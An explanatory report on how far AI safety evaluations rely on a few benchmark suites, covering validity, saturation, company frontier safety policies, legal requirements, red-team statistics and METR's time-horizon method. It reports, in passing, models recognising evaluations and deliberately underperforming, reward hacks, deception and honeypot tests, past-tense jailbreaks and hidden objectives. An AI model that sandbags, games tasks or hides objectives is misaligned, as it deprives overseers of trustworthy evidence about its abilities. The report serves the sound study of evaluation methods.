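# How far AI safety evaluations rest on a few benchmark suites, and whether their results transfer to real use

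## What a benchmark samples, and what it means for a result to transfer

AI safety evaluations test AI models for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, usually before a company releases them. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers all run these evaluations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on the results.

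Much of this testing uses benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GSM8K, a widely used example, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems. The model's short answer counts as right only if it matches the reference answer exactly. A suite is one or more benchmarks that evaluators run together to support a single judgement, for instance that a model could not help a novice make a biological weapon.

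No benchmark contains every task its users care about. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. The benchmark population is the kinds of tasks, prompts or situations from which the sample is drawn. The deployment population is the tasks, prompts and situations that arise in real use. Transfer is the degree to which a result on the benchmark population holds in the deployment population.

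A benchmark's questions can differ from the problems its results are meant to cover in ways that are easy to miss. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that success on those questions would therefore not predict performance on problems with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

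### What safety tests measure

Safety tests measure what a model can do (its capabilities), what it tends to do (its propensities), and how well its safeguards hold. A capability test might ask the model to break into a practice computer network. A propensity test might place it in a situation where lying would help it finish a task, and record whether it lies. In a safeguard test, someone tries to get harmful help from a model trained to refuse, or to bypass the filters around it.

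The deployment population depends on what is being evaluated. For a capability, it includes the tasks that a determined user would set, with good tools and repeated attempts. For a propensity, it is ordinary situations in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Propensities are also harder to test because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. For safeguards, it is the prompts an adversary picks. An average over a fixed list of harmful requests is a poor guide here because the attacker needs only one wording that works. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to bypass a model's safety training. A benchmark with no past-tense requests would have missed that weakness, however many items it had.

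### Three kinds of validity

Validity is the psychologists' term for whether a test supports the conclusion that people draw from it. Three kinds matter most here.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the property its makers claim it measures. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes short passages about two people, each followed by a question the passage doesn't answer, such as whether the man or the woman at a gym is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks the man may be reproducing a stereotype, or it may be reasoning badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the ranking on BBQ's accuracy score was more similar to the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Recent commercial releases often report BBQ accuracy as their only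 bias result.

A benchmark has criterion validity if its scores agree with an accepted standard or predict an outcome that people care about. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models, so the benchmarks did not predict the increase in errors.

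External validity is whether a result holds outside the conditions of the test. The Epic sepsis model, a widely deployed hospital warning system, performed strongly in internal validation but missed 67% of sepsis cases in use (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026, *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*). Although it predicts one disease and is not a chatbot, it shows how external validity can fail, with good results where its builders tested it and poor results elsewhere.

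All three depend on the claim as much as on the test. In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel uses the example of GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%, and presented this as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning". From the same score, one reader might conclude that the model reasons at graduate level, another that it can write a research paper, and a third that it can help with school homework. Reuel doubts even the claim about reasoning, because the questions cover only three subjects and a model can choose the right option without reasoning.

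### The arithmetic of transfer

External validity becomes easier to discuss with a little arithmetic. Suppose that tasks fall into types. For each type *i*, let *p* be its share of the suite and *s* the model's success rate on it in the suite. Let *q* be its share of real use and *r* the success rate there. Then:

suite score = Σ *pᵢ* × *sᵢ*

deployed rate = Σ *qᵢ* × *rᵢ*

The difference between the two splits into two parts:

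deployed rate − suite score = Σ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) × *sᵢ* + Σ *qᵢ* × (*rᵢ* − *sᵢ*)

The sum before the plus sign is the mix effect, which arises when real use contains the task types in different proportions than the suite does. The sum after it is the within-type effect, which arises when results on tasks of the same nominal type are better or worse in real use than in the suite.

This example uses invented numbers and a hypothetical benchmark suite with two types of task. Tidy tasks have clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. Messy tasks have vague instructions, missing information or other people who obstruct the work.

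| | Tidy: share × success | Messy: share × success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite | 90% × 0.8 | 10% × 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Real shares, suite success rates | 40% × 0.8 | 60% × 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Real shares, real success rates | 40% × 0.7 | 60% × 0.2 | 0.40 |

The model is the same in every row. The mix effect lowers the score by 0.25, and a drop of 0.10 within each type lowers it by another 0.10.

The two effects need different corrections. Anyone who knows the success rate for each type and each type's share of real use can correct the mix effect by reweighting, without running new tests. This requires evaluators to publish results by type, since the overall figure of 0.75 doesn't reveal the success rate of 0.3 for one type. Mondal and Bhardwaj use the term "distributional concealment" for a good average that hides a severe failure in one group or setting. They list it among the recurring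 faults in 28 deployment cases, though a collection of documented cases cannot show how common the fault is.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If the suite has 100 tasks, only ten are messy. Reweighting raises the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of the score from about 0.04 to about 0.09, because 60% of the estimate now depends on those ten tasks. If the suite has no tasks of a given type, there is no success rate to reweight.

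Reweighting cannot remove the within-type effect. Measuring it requires observing the model in real use, or in something much closer to it, and the choice of tasks matters. Suppose that success on messy tasks falls by 0.2 in real use while success on tidy tasks stays the same. An evaluator who repeats the suite under realistic conditions but keeps its 90/10 mix will see the score fall from 0.75 to 0.73. At the real shares, the success rate falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

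The within-type effect can also make a model perform better in use than it did on the benchmark. Bengio and colleagues note that models do better on hard problems when they have more computing power at the time of use, so a user who uses more than the evaluators did may get better results than the suite suggested. This is welcome in a product, but if the capability is dangerous, it means the suite understated the danger.

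### Saturation

A suite saturates when the best models score so near the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them or measure the limit of their ability. To test for this, Desai and colleagues measured the gap between the top and median models' scores on a normalised scale and excluded any benchmark where the gap was below 0.05, which removed four of their 56. This test can also exclude benchmarks that are not saturated, because a set of tasks that nearly every model fails would show a small gap too.

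For safety purposes, losing the upper bound on a model's ability is worse than losing the ranking of models. Evaluators can estimate the limit of a model's ability when it fails most of a hard suite, but a score of 98% gives them only a lower bound. They then can't argue that the model is safe because it fails tests that a dangerous model would pass.

Saturation is weak evidence of success in real use, however. If the model in the worked example succeeded at every tidy task but did not improve on the messy ones, its suite score would rise to 0.93. With the mix of tidy and messy tasks found in real use, its success rate would be 0.58, before counting any within-type effect. A saturated suite can therefore leave unknown both the most a model can do and how often it fails in everyday work.

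### Why two suites may amount to one piece of evidence

Evaluators often answer doubts about one suite by pointing to another that gives a similar result. How much this adds depends on what the two have in common. Suppose a separate team builds a second suite, also 90% tidy, and the model scores 0.76 on it. The agreement makes it less likely that 0.75 was a fluke of the particular items. It doesn't address the gap between 0.75 and the deployed rate of 0.40, because both suites contain few messy tasks. Adding more items of the same kind would shrink the chance error towards zero but leave the gap of 0.35. A small suite of messy tasks would be more informative about the deployed rate.

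Shared scoring methods cause a similar problem, and in this case there is evidence from real benchmarks. Desai and colleagues examined what predicts whether two benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension or refusal rank models alike. Sharing an answer format (multiple choice, free text with an exact-match check, or free text with a language model as judge) was a stronger predictor than sharing a subject, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138. When they reduced format to two categories, judged by a language model or not, the effect of shared subject disappeared. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than with the free-text refusal tests.

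This finding is limited because the analysis does not control for general ability, which may drive scores on many benchmarks at once. Rankings on safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often correlated weakly or even negatively. That does not always mean one of the benchmarks is bad, because the same label may cover several distinct properties, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a developer who reports one refusal benchmark might have reported quite a different ranking with another.

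### How the field builds its benchmarks

The review by Bean and colleagues, led by a team at the University of Oxford, gives the broadest picture of common practice. The team began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. The language model GPT-4o mini then screened out articles that were off topic or introduced no benchmark, which left 522, and 29 expert reviewers cut these to 445 by hand. Each remaining article was assigned to one reviewer, who used a shared codebook to record the property the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

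The main findings were:

- 78.2% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only artificial ones.
- 12.3% took all their items from whatever data was readily available, and a further 27.0% did so in part. Only 7.0% relied purely on random sampling from a defined set of tasks.
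- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

The figures on sampling and realism matter most for judging transfer. Reweighting requires a defined set of task types, and most benchmarks include no comparison with realistic conditions, so their users cannot estimate how those conditions change results within a task type.

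The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect, so many of the judgements were debatable. The review also covers only conference papers and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It therefore provides no direct evidence on whether the in-house suites that developers use in their own safety decisions are better or worse.

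### The "evaluation gap"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evaluation gap". The term means that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus across jurisdictions that the gap exists and needs closing promptly.

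Bengio and colleagues trace it to three limitations. First, many benchmarks do not accurately measure the capability they claim to assess (a failure of construct validity), partly because multiple-choice questions let models reach right answers by shortcuts. Second, benchmark performance alone predicts real behaviour poorly. In one medical study, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Third, testers cannot foresee every way people will use a model or every way it will fail. In the arithmetic above, this means that some types of task have a share of zero in the suite and an unknown share in real use.

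Test results can overstate or understate what a system does in real use. Bengio and colleagues say that tests seem to overstate how useful systems are in practice, but they also warn that tests may miss dangerous capabilities, because some models can tell a test from real use or underperform when tested. A developer who knows only that a gap exists therefore cannot correct for it by adding a safety margin to every score. The score may need to be adjusted down for a coding assistant and up for a model that might help with a cyber attack.

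## Which tests company safety policies and laws rely on

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's Frontier Safety Framework are published policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Before releasing a model, each company tests it, judges whether it has reached a threshold, and explains that judgement in a system card, the report published with the model.

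### From a score to a safeguard

The thresholds describe real-world effects rather than test scores. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a model at the CB-1 level could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), a model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Neither definition includes a test, so someone has to choose tasks that stand in for the ability and decide what score would meet the threshold.

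OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework used "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests, set in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. The company then checks the result with slower methods, such as having outside experts try to draw out the ability. Google's February 2025 framework used a similar "alert threshold". Both companies choose their own tests and threshold scores.

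GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, went through all of these steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that bear on a threshold in each area of risk from "additional informational assessments", so a score can appear in the card without counting toward the threshold decision. OpenAI concluded that both models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI then tightened its default restrictions on risky requests and acknowledged that the new models were less useful than the earlier GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes a less clear-cut decision from the same card, in which OpenAI placed Astra at the High threshold for AI self-improvement (the ability to help build better AI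 systems) and Sol below it.

### The rule-out argument

To conclude that a model has not reached a threshold, a developer has to argue from the model's failures. The rule-out argument holds that a model is safe in some respect because it fails tests that a dangerous model would pass. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. A model needs a certain ability to cause the harm in question.
2. Any model with that ability would score at least *T* on the suite.
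3. The evaluators saw close to the model's best performance, and users will not get much more out of it after release.
4. The model scored below *T*.

It follows that the model lacks the ability and cannot cause the harm.

The test itself supplies only the fourth premise. The first comes from a threat model, an account of how an attacker would proceed, and it fails if there is another route to the same harm. The second is a claim about transfer, and it fails if the suite requires a skill that a dangerous model might not need, such as using an unfamiliar software tool that a human accomplice could operate.

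The third premise fails if users use more computing power than the evaluators did, or if the model deliberately underperforms because it recognises the test. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when OpenAI was evaluating it than GPT-6 Astra did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

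When a suite is saturated, the fourth premise fails because the model scores above *T*, and the suite has no room for a higher cutoff. The high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous either. Under the second premise, dangerous models pass the suite, but harmless models may pass it too. The result is therefore inconclusive about whether the model has reached the threshold.

When evidence is inconclusive, developers have sometimes acted as if the model had crossed the threshold. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI "decided to treat this launch as High" in biology and chemistry, which activated the safeguards for that level (*ChatGPT agent System Card*, July 2025). Developers have also looked for specific weaknesses rather than a low overall score. Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for Claude Opus 5.5 partly because the model had not improved on several failings that the company considered disqualifying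 in Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 2026).

That is still a rule-out argument, but with a list of failings in place of *T*. Its second premise is now that a model able to replace rare experts would not have these failings. The argument is persuasive if the model has to work alone, but less so if a competent user could notice and correct the failings. Anthropic held its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

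Showing that a model has a dangerous ability is logically simpler than showing that it lacks one, because one reproducible success is enough, however many other tasks the model fails. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems during an evaluation by the security firm Irregular.

### How many suites stand behind each judgement

Cybersecurity has the most publicly named suites. Anthropic lists ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym among its evaluations of Mythos 5.1. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's newest model in late October. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that the model scored 88.2%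 on SEC-bench Pro, which tests finding flaws in real software; 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests exploiting flaws; and 71.0% on CWE-bench, Collinear's test of fixing flaws.

OpenAI and Anthropic also cite their own tests. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 on flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that became public between June and August 2026. CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* reports that Mythos 5.2, from November, found 14.4% more vulnerabilities than Mythos 5.1 in an internal evaluation.

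For the other areas, the developers' summaries and contents lists mostly describe types of test. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers static and multi-turn jailbreak evaluations, in which testers try to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. It also covers external tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the research organisation Apollo Research.

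| Risk area | Tests that developers cite | Common to several developers | At its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | OpenAI: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, Irregular's challenges, in-house browser test. Anthropic: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, in-house discovery test. Google: ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro, Collinear's CWE-bench | ExploitGym (all three), ExploitBench (OpenAI and Anthropic) | ExploitBench, at 100% |
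| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI: separate groups of tests for High and Critical. Anthropic: a portfolio that it judges as a whole. Google: threshold assessment, static tests, outside testing | Summaries name no suite | Summaries give no scores |
| AI research | OpenAI: tests for the High self-improvement threshold. Anthropic: internal measures of development speed, outside testing by METR | Summaries name no suite | Summaries give no scores |
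| Refusal and resistance to attack | OpenAI: difficult prompts, static and multi-turn jailbreaks. Anthropic: its own standard set, single-turn and multi-turn. Google: Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark | Summaries name no common suite | Gray Swan's benchmark: no attack succeeded against Carbon |
| Behaviour in staged or agentic tasks | OpenAI: deception and honeypot tests, UK AISI, Apollo Research. Google: rate of cheating on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Summaries name no common suite | Successful cheating: 0% for Carbon |

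METR, in the third row, is a research organisation that tests AI models. A honeypot is a tempting opportunity to misbehave that testers plant for the model. Prompt injection means hiding instructions to the model in material that it reads.

These accounts name only a few cyber tests: two for GPT-6 Astra, at least four for Mythos 5.1 and three for Carbon. The tests are not equally informative. ExploitBench can no longer distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a stronger model, while ExploitGym still leaves room for scores higher than any listed. In biology, the number of suites matters less than how the developer combines them, because Anthropic reaches one verdict on its whole portfolio. Its summary doesn't show whether one test decided that verdict or many tests agreed.

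OpenAI also used ExploitGym for one of its honeypot tests, planting the temptation inside difficult ExploitGym problems. The same tasks therefore help OpenAI judge both what the model can do and how it behaves, so a flaw in them could mislead OpenAI about both.

### What the law requires of tests

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", but its provisions for classifying and evaluating these models name no benchmark suite, which leaves the choice to developers. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes such capabilities when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Annex XIII lists benchmark results among the criteria for classification, along with the model's size, training data and number of users. Article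 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing.

The Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific about the quality of evaluations. It requires signatories' evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It lists question sets, task-based tests, adversarial testing and studies of uplift (how much better people do a task with the model than without it) as possible methods. Developers still choose the tests, but if they cite a suite under the Code, they have to be ready to argue that its results hold outside the test.

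California's SB-53 is even less specific. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes the law's main requirements as a transparency report on catastrophic risk, written by the developer, and a 15-day window for reporting critical incidents. An earlier bill, SB-1047, would have required a third-party safety determination, but the governor vetoed it.

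Singapore comes closest to prescribing particular tests. Under its AI Verify scheme, organisations run a standard toolkit and complete a questionnaire, and outsiders can repeat the tests. The toolkit covers areas including demographic bias and robustness to specified inputs, but not hidden objectives or the tendency to deceive.

Seth and Sankarapu place these schemes in an inventory of 21 instruments, 17 of them national or international rules made after 2019 and four included for comparison. For each instrument, they ask how much access to a model the evidence it accepts requires. Their scale runs from watching outputs to reading documents, partial access to the model's internals, full access, and finally verification by the state. They then compare the required access with what outside evaluators could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They rate an instrument green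 if evaluators have enough access, amber if special arrangements could close the gap, and red if the necessary access does not exist at scale.

In their table, 16 rows are amber, including Article 55 and the Code of Practice, and three are red, including SB-53. The Singapore scheme is part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution has no colour.

Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as evidence that a model has a capability, or that a capability has narrow limits, but not as proof that the model has no hidden objectives or that its catastrophic capabilities are bounded. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it, so no number of these records can distinguish the two. The rule-out argument involves both narrow and broad claims about capability. A developer may start by claiming that a model cannot complete a defined laboratory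 planning task, which is a narrow limit, and go on to claim that it could not help create a new weapon, which by Seth and Sankarapu's reasoning is too broad for behavioural tests to prove.

The colours depend heavily on how one reads the laws. In the worked entry for SB-53, the explicit requirement is a report on risk assessment. Seth and Sankarapu also read into the law an "implicit technical assumption" that developers must show a model gives no help with weapons of mass destruction and has no early signs of escaping control. They mention hidden objectives only when explaining the red colour. A reader who takes the law to require only an honest account of the developer's tests would have less reason to colour it red. They also checked only four of the 21 rows against primary legal text and used secondary sources for the rest. These objections weaken their claim that governments now demand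 proof of absence, but not their logical point about absence.

Seth and Sankarapu propose supplementing behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model, for example from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, such probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside evaluators seldom have the access needed to repeat this, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

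### How much a clean result proves

Even a well-chosen suite has a limited number of items, which limits what a result without failures can establish. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that limit for tests in which evaluators send a model harmful prompts and count the harmful answers. Suppose that an unsafe model gives a harmful answer at rate *p*, and an acceptable model at half that rate. If *n* independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds that the model is the unsafe one change by the factor

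Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

A factor of 1 means the evaluator has learned nothing from the test. AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If *p* is 1 in 100, a clean result gives a factor of about 0.07, so an evaluator who began with a 50% suspicion should lower it to about 7%. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the factor is 0.77 and the suspicion falls only to about 44%.

| Rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts show none | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% | Prompts needed to shift the odds 100-fold |
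|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 921,028 |

The last column shows the standard for someone who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The largest of the eight suites that Kaur audited has 2,100 prompts, enough to meet this standard for harms that appear once in 100 prompts but not for those that appear once in 1,000. Safety benchmarks can therefore settle questions about frequent harms, so Kaur rejects the view that they are nearly worthless, but they provide very little evidence about rare, catastrophic harms.

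Comparing two models takes more data than certifying one. If a new model halves a 1% harm rate, the eight suites would detect the improvement 14.9% to 59.3% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, evaluators would need about 3,679 prompts per model.

These figures assume that every prompt is an independent trial, which tends to overstate how much information the prompts provide. Benchmarks often include many variants of one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the next. With 25 variants per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

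Published results do not always let readers convert the share of prompts that produced harm into the share of responses that were harmful. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led Claude 2 to give a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the per-response rate, which matters for deployment because users receive individual responses.

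A skilled attacker can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur considers a testing campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts to match that at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign would break 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show by itself that a test is good. Evaluators also need to try the attack on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and to know how often it works on models that are acceptably safe. Kaur found that almost no laboratory reports the success rate on acceptably safe models.

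The same reasoning also shows what saturation does to capability suites. In a hypothetical suite, 95% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones would pass. A fail would divide the odds that a model is dangerous by 16, and a pass would multiply them by nearly five. As models' general capabilities improve, 95% of harmless models may pass too. A pass would then leave the odds unchanged, and almost no model would fail.

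This arithmetic doesn't correct for a poor choice of prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. On a measure of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 against one another and about 0.06 against the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, and these benchmarks are meant to resemble attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can say how well the benchmarks represent them. The harm rates in the calculations are also assumptions. An evaluator can use them to work out how large a test a given claim needs, but not which row of the table a real danger belongs in.

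### The case for shared suites

If the law leaves the choice to developers, each could build its own tests and stop using common ones, which would make it harder to compare models from different companies. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.8%. These scores can be compared at least roughly, provided that the two companies gave their models similar tools and numbers of attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts on OpenAI's browser test, and Anthropic reports a 14.4% gain on its internal one, but these two results cannot be compared because they come from different tests.

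Common suites also help outsiders check a developer's work. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's 217-page safety report on Argon, thezvi complains of often finding scores with no way to tell what they meant. If other laboratories use the same suite, outsiders can compare a model's score with those of other models. Common suites also let companies share costs. Few companies would want to write 30,000 independent prompts for a single category of harm, but several could pay for one collection.

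Sharing a suite also has drawbacks. Once it is public, its items can end up in training data, and developers can tune their models to it. Kaur treats saturation as a structural consequence of publishing test sets. The flaws in OpenAI's in-house browser test are less likely to have been in the model's training data, because they became public only in the summer of 2026. Sharing can also leave companies with the same blind spots. If ExploitGym omits an important kind of attack, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have the same gap in their evidence.

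Kaur proposes that independent bodies hold test sets privately and control access to them. This would keep the items out of training data while still letting outsiders compare developers. For any test of raw capability, each developer would have to hand over a version of its model without the usual safeguards, as Google did for Carbon's cyber scores. Developers would also have to accept results they could not preview.

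## METR's time-horizon suite and the limits of its longest tasks

METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, already resembles the independent test-keepers that Kaur proposes. It tests companies' models on its own tasks, most of which it keeps unpublished. It reports each result as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart of these horizons obsessively, and OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other on it. METR is funded mainly by private philanthropies, though the major AI companies give it free computing credits.

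The time horizon matters for safety because some feared harms, such as a model automating AI research, would require the model to complete long tasks alone. A developer who wants to rule out that ability needs an upper limit on what the model can do. METR's suite could provide that limit until 2026, when models began to solve its hardest tasks.

### Tasks, human times and runs

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists three sources for the tasks: RE-Bench, HCAST and a set of shorter software tasks written for the purpose. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. The easiest, such as a factual question about a programming language's syntax, take a person a few seconds. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes two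 much longer tasks. One is to write a faster version of a tool that tests trading strategies on past data, which takes a programmer about eight hours. The other takes about 30 hours and is to repair the control software of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip.

METR requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is closer to what METR wants, since each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

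To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt it as fast as they can, with generally the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that three people finish in two, four and eight hours counts as a four-hour task. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

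Before testing a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and feeds results back to it, and adjusts the set-up using a small group of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set. Reviewers look for runs that exhausted their computing budget and for reward hacks, in which the model gets a task marked as solved without solving it as intended. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

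### From success rates to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, with the aim of expressing a model's ability in human terms. The calculation fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. In a simple version, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

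success = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. Each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. If *h* is four hours, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

METR's curve has a second adjustable number, the slope *b*:

success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

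The simple version sets *b* to 1, which gives an 80% horizon of one hour when the 50% horizon is four hours. If *b* is 2, success falls more sharply around the four-hour mark, and the 80% horizon is two hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ in how reliable they are on shorter tasks.

Even a good 50% horizon is weak evidence of high reliability. By a simple calculation, a model with a four-hour 50% horizon reaches 99% success only on tasks of about two and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and one broken task could distort the estimate.

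The 50% figure also blends tasks that a model reliably solves with tasks that it reliably fails. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. However, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the method, reports that, across the full range of task lengths, the time human experts need strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR attributes this to agents failing more often at stringing many steps together than at any single step.

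The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, though it is often mistaken for the time a model can keep working unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. The measure is useful because it puts very unequal models on one scale. According to Lee, GPT-2 managed tasks that take people about two seconds, GPT-4 about four minutes, o1 about 40 minutes and GPT-5 about three hours.

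### Why a few long tasks decide the estimate

To place the midpoint of the curve, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the suite in January. It has 228 tasks, more than the original, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more.

As a simplified case, suppose a model solves nearly every task shorter than 20 hours, so the estimate depends on five tasks of 20 hours each. With the simple curve, the horizon is 20 hours multiplied by the odds of success on those five tasks.

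| Tasks solved out of five | Success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5 hours |
| 2 | 40% | 13 hours |
| 3 | 60% | 30 hours |
| 4 | 80% | 80 hours |
| 5 | 100% | No upper limit |

If the model's true horizon is 20 hours, it has a 50% chance of solving each task. It will solve two or three of the five about 63% of the time, and one or four about 31% of the time. Luck alone could therefore put the estimate anywhere from five to 80 hours. With 50 such tasks, the range within one standard error of the true value would be about 15 to 27 hours. Running each task six times helps less than it might seem to, because a model that fails a task once often fails it every time. METR's actual fit also uses the shorter tasks, which make the estimate more stable as long as the model fails some of them.

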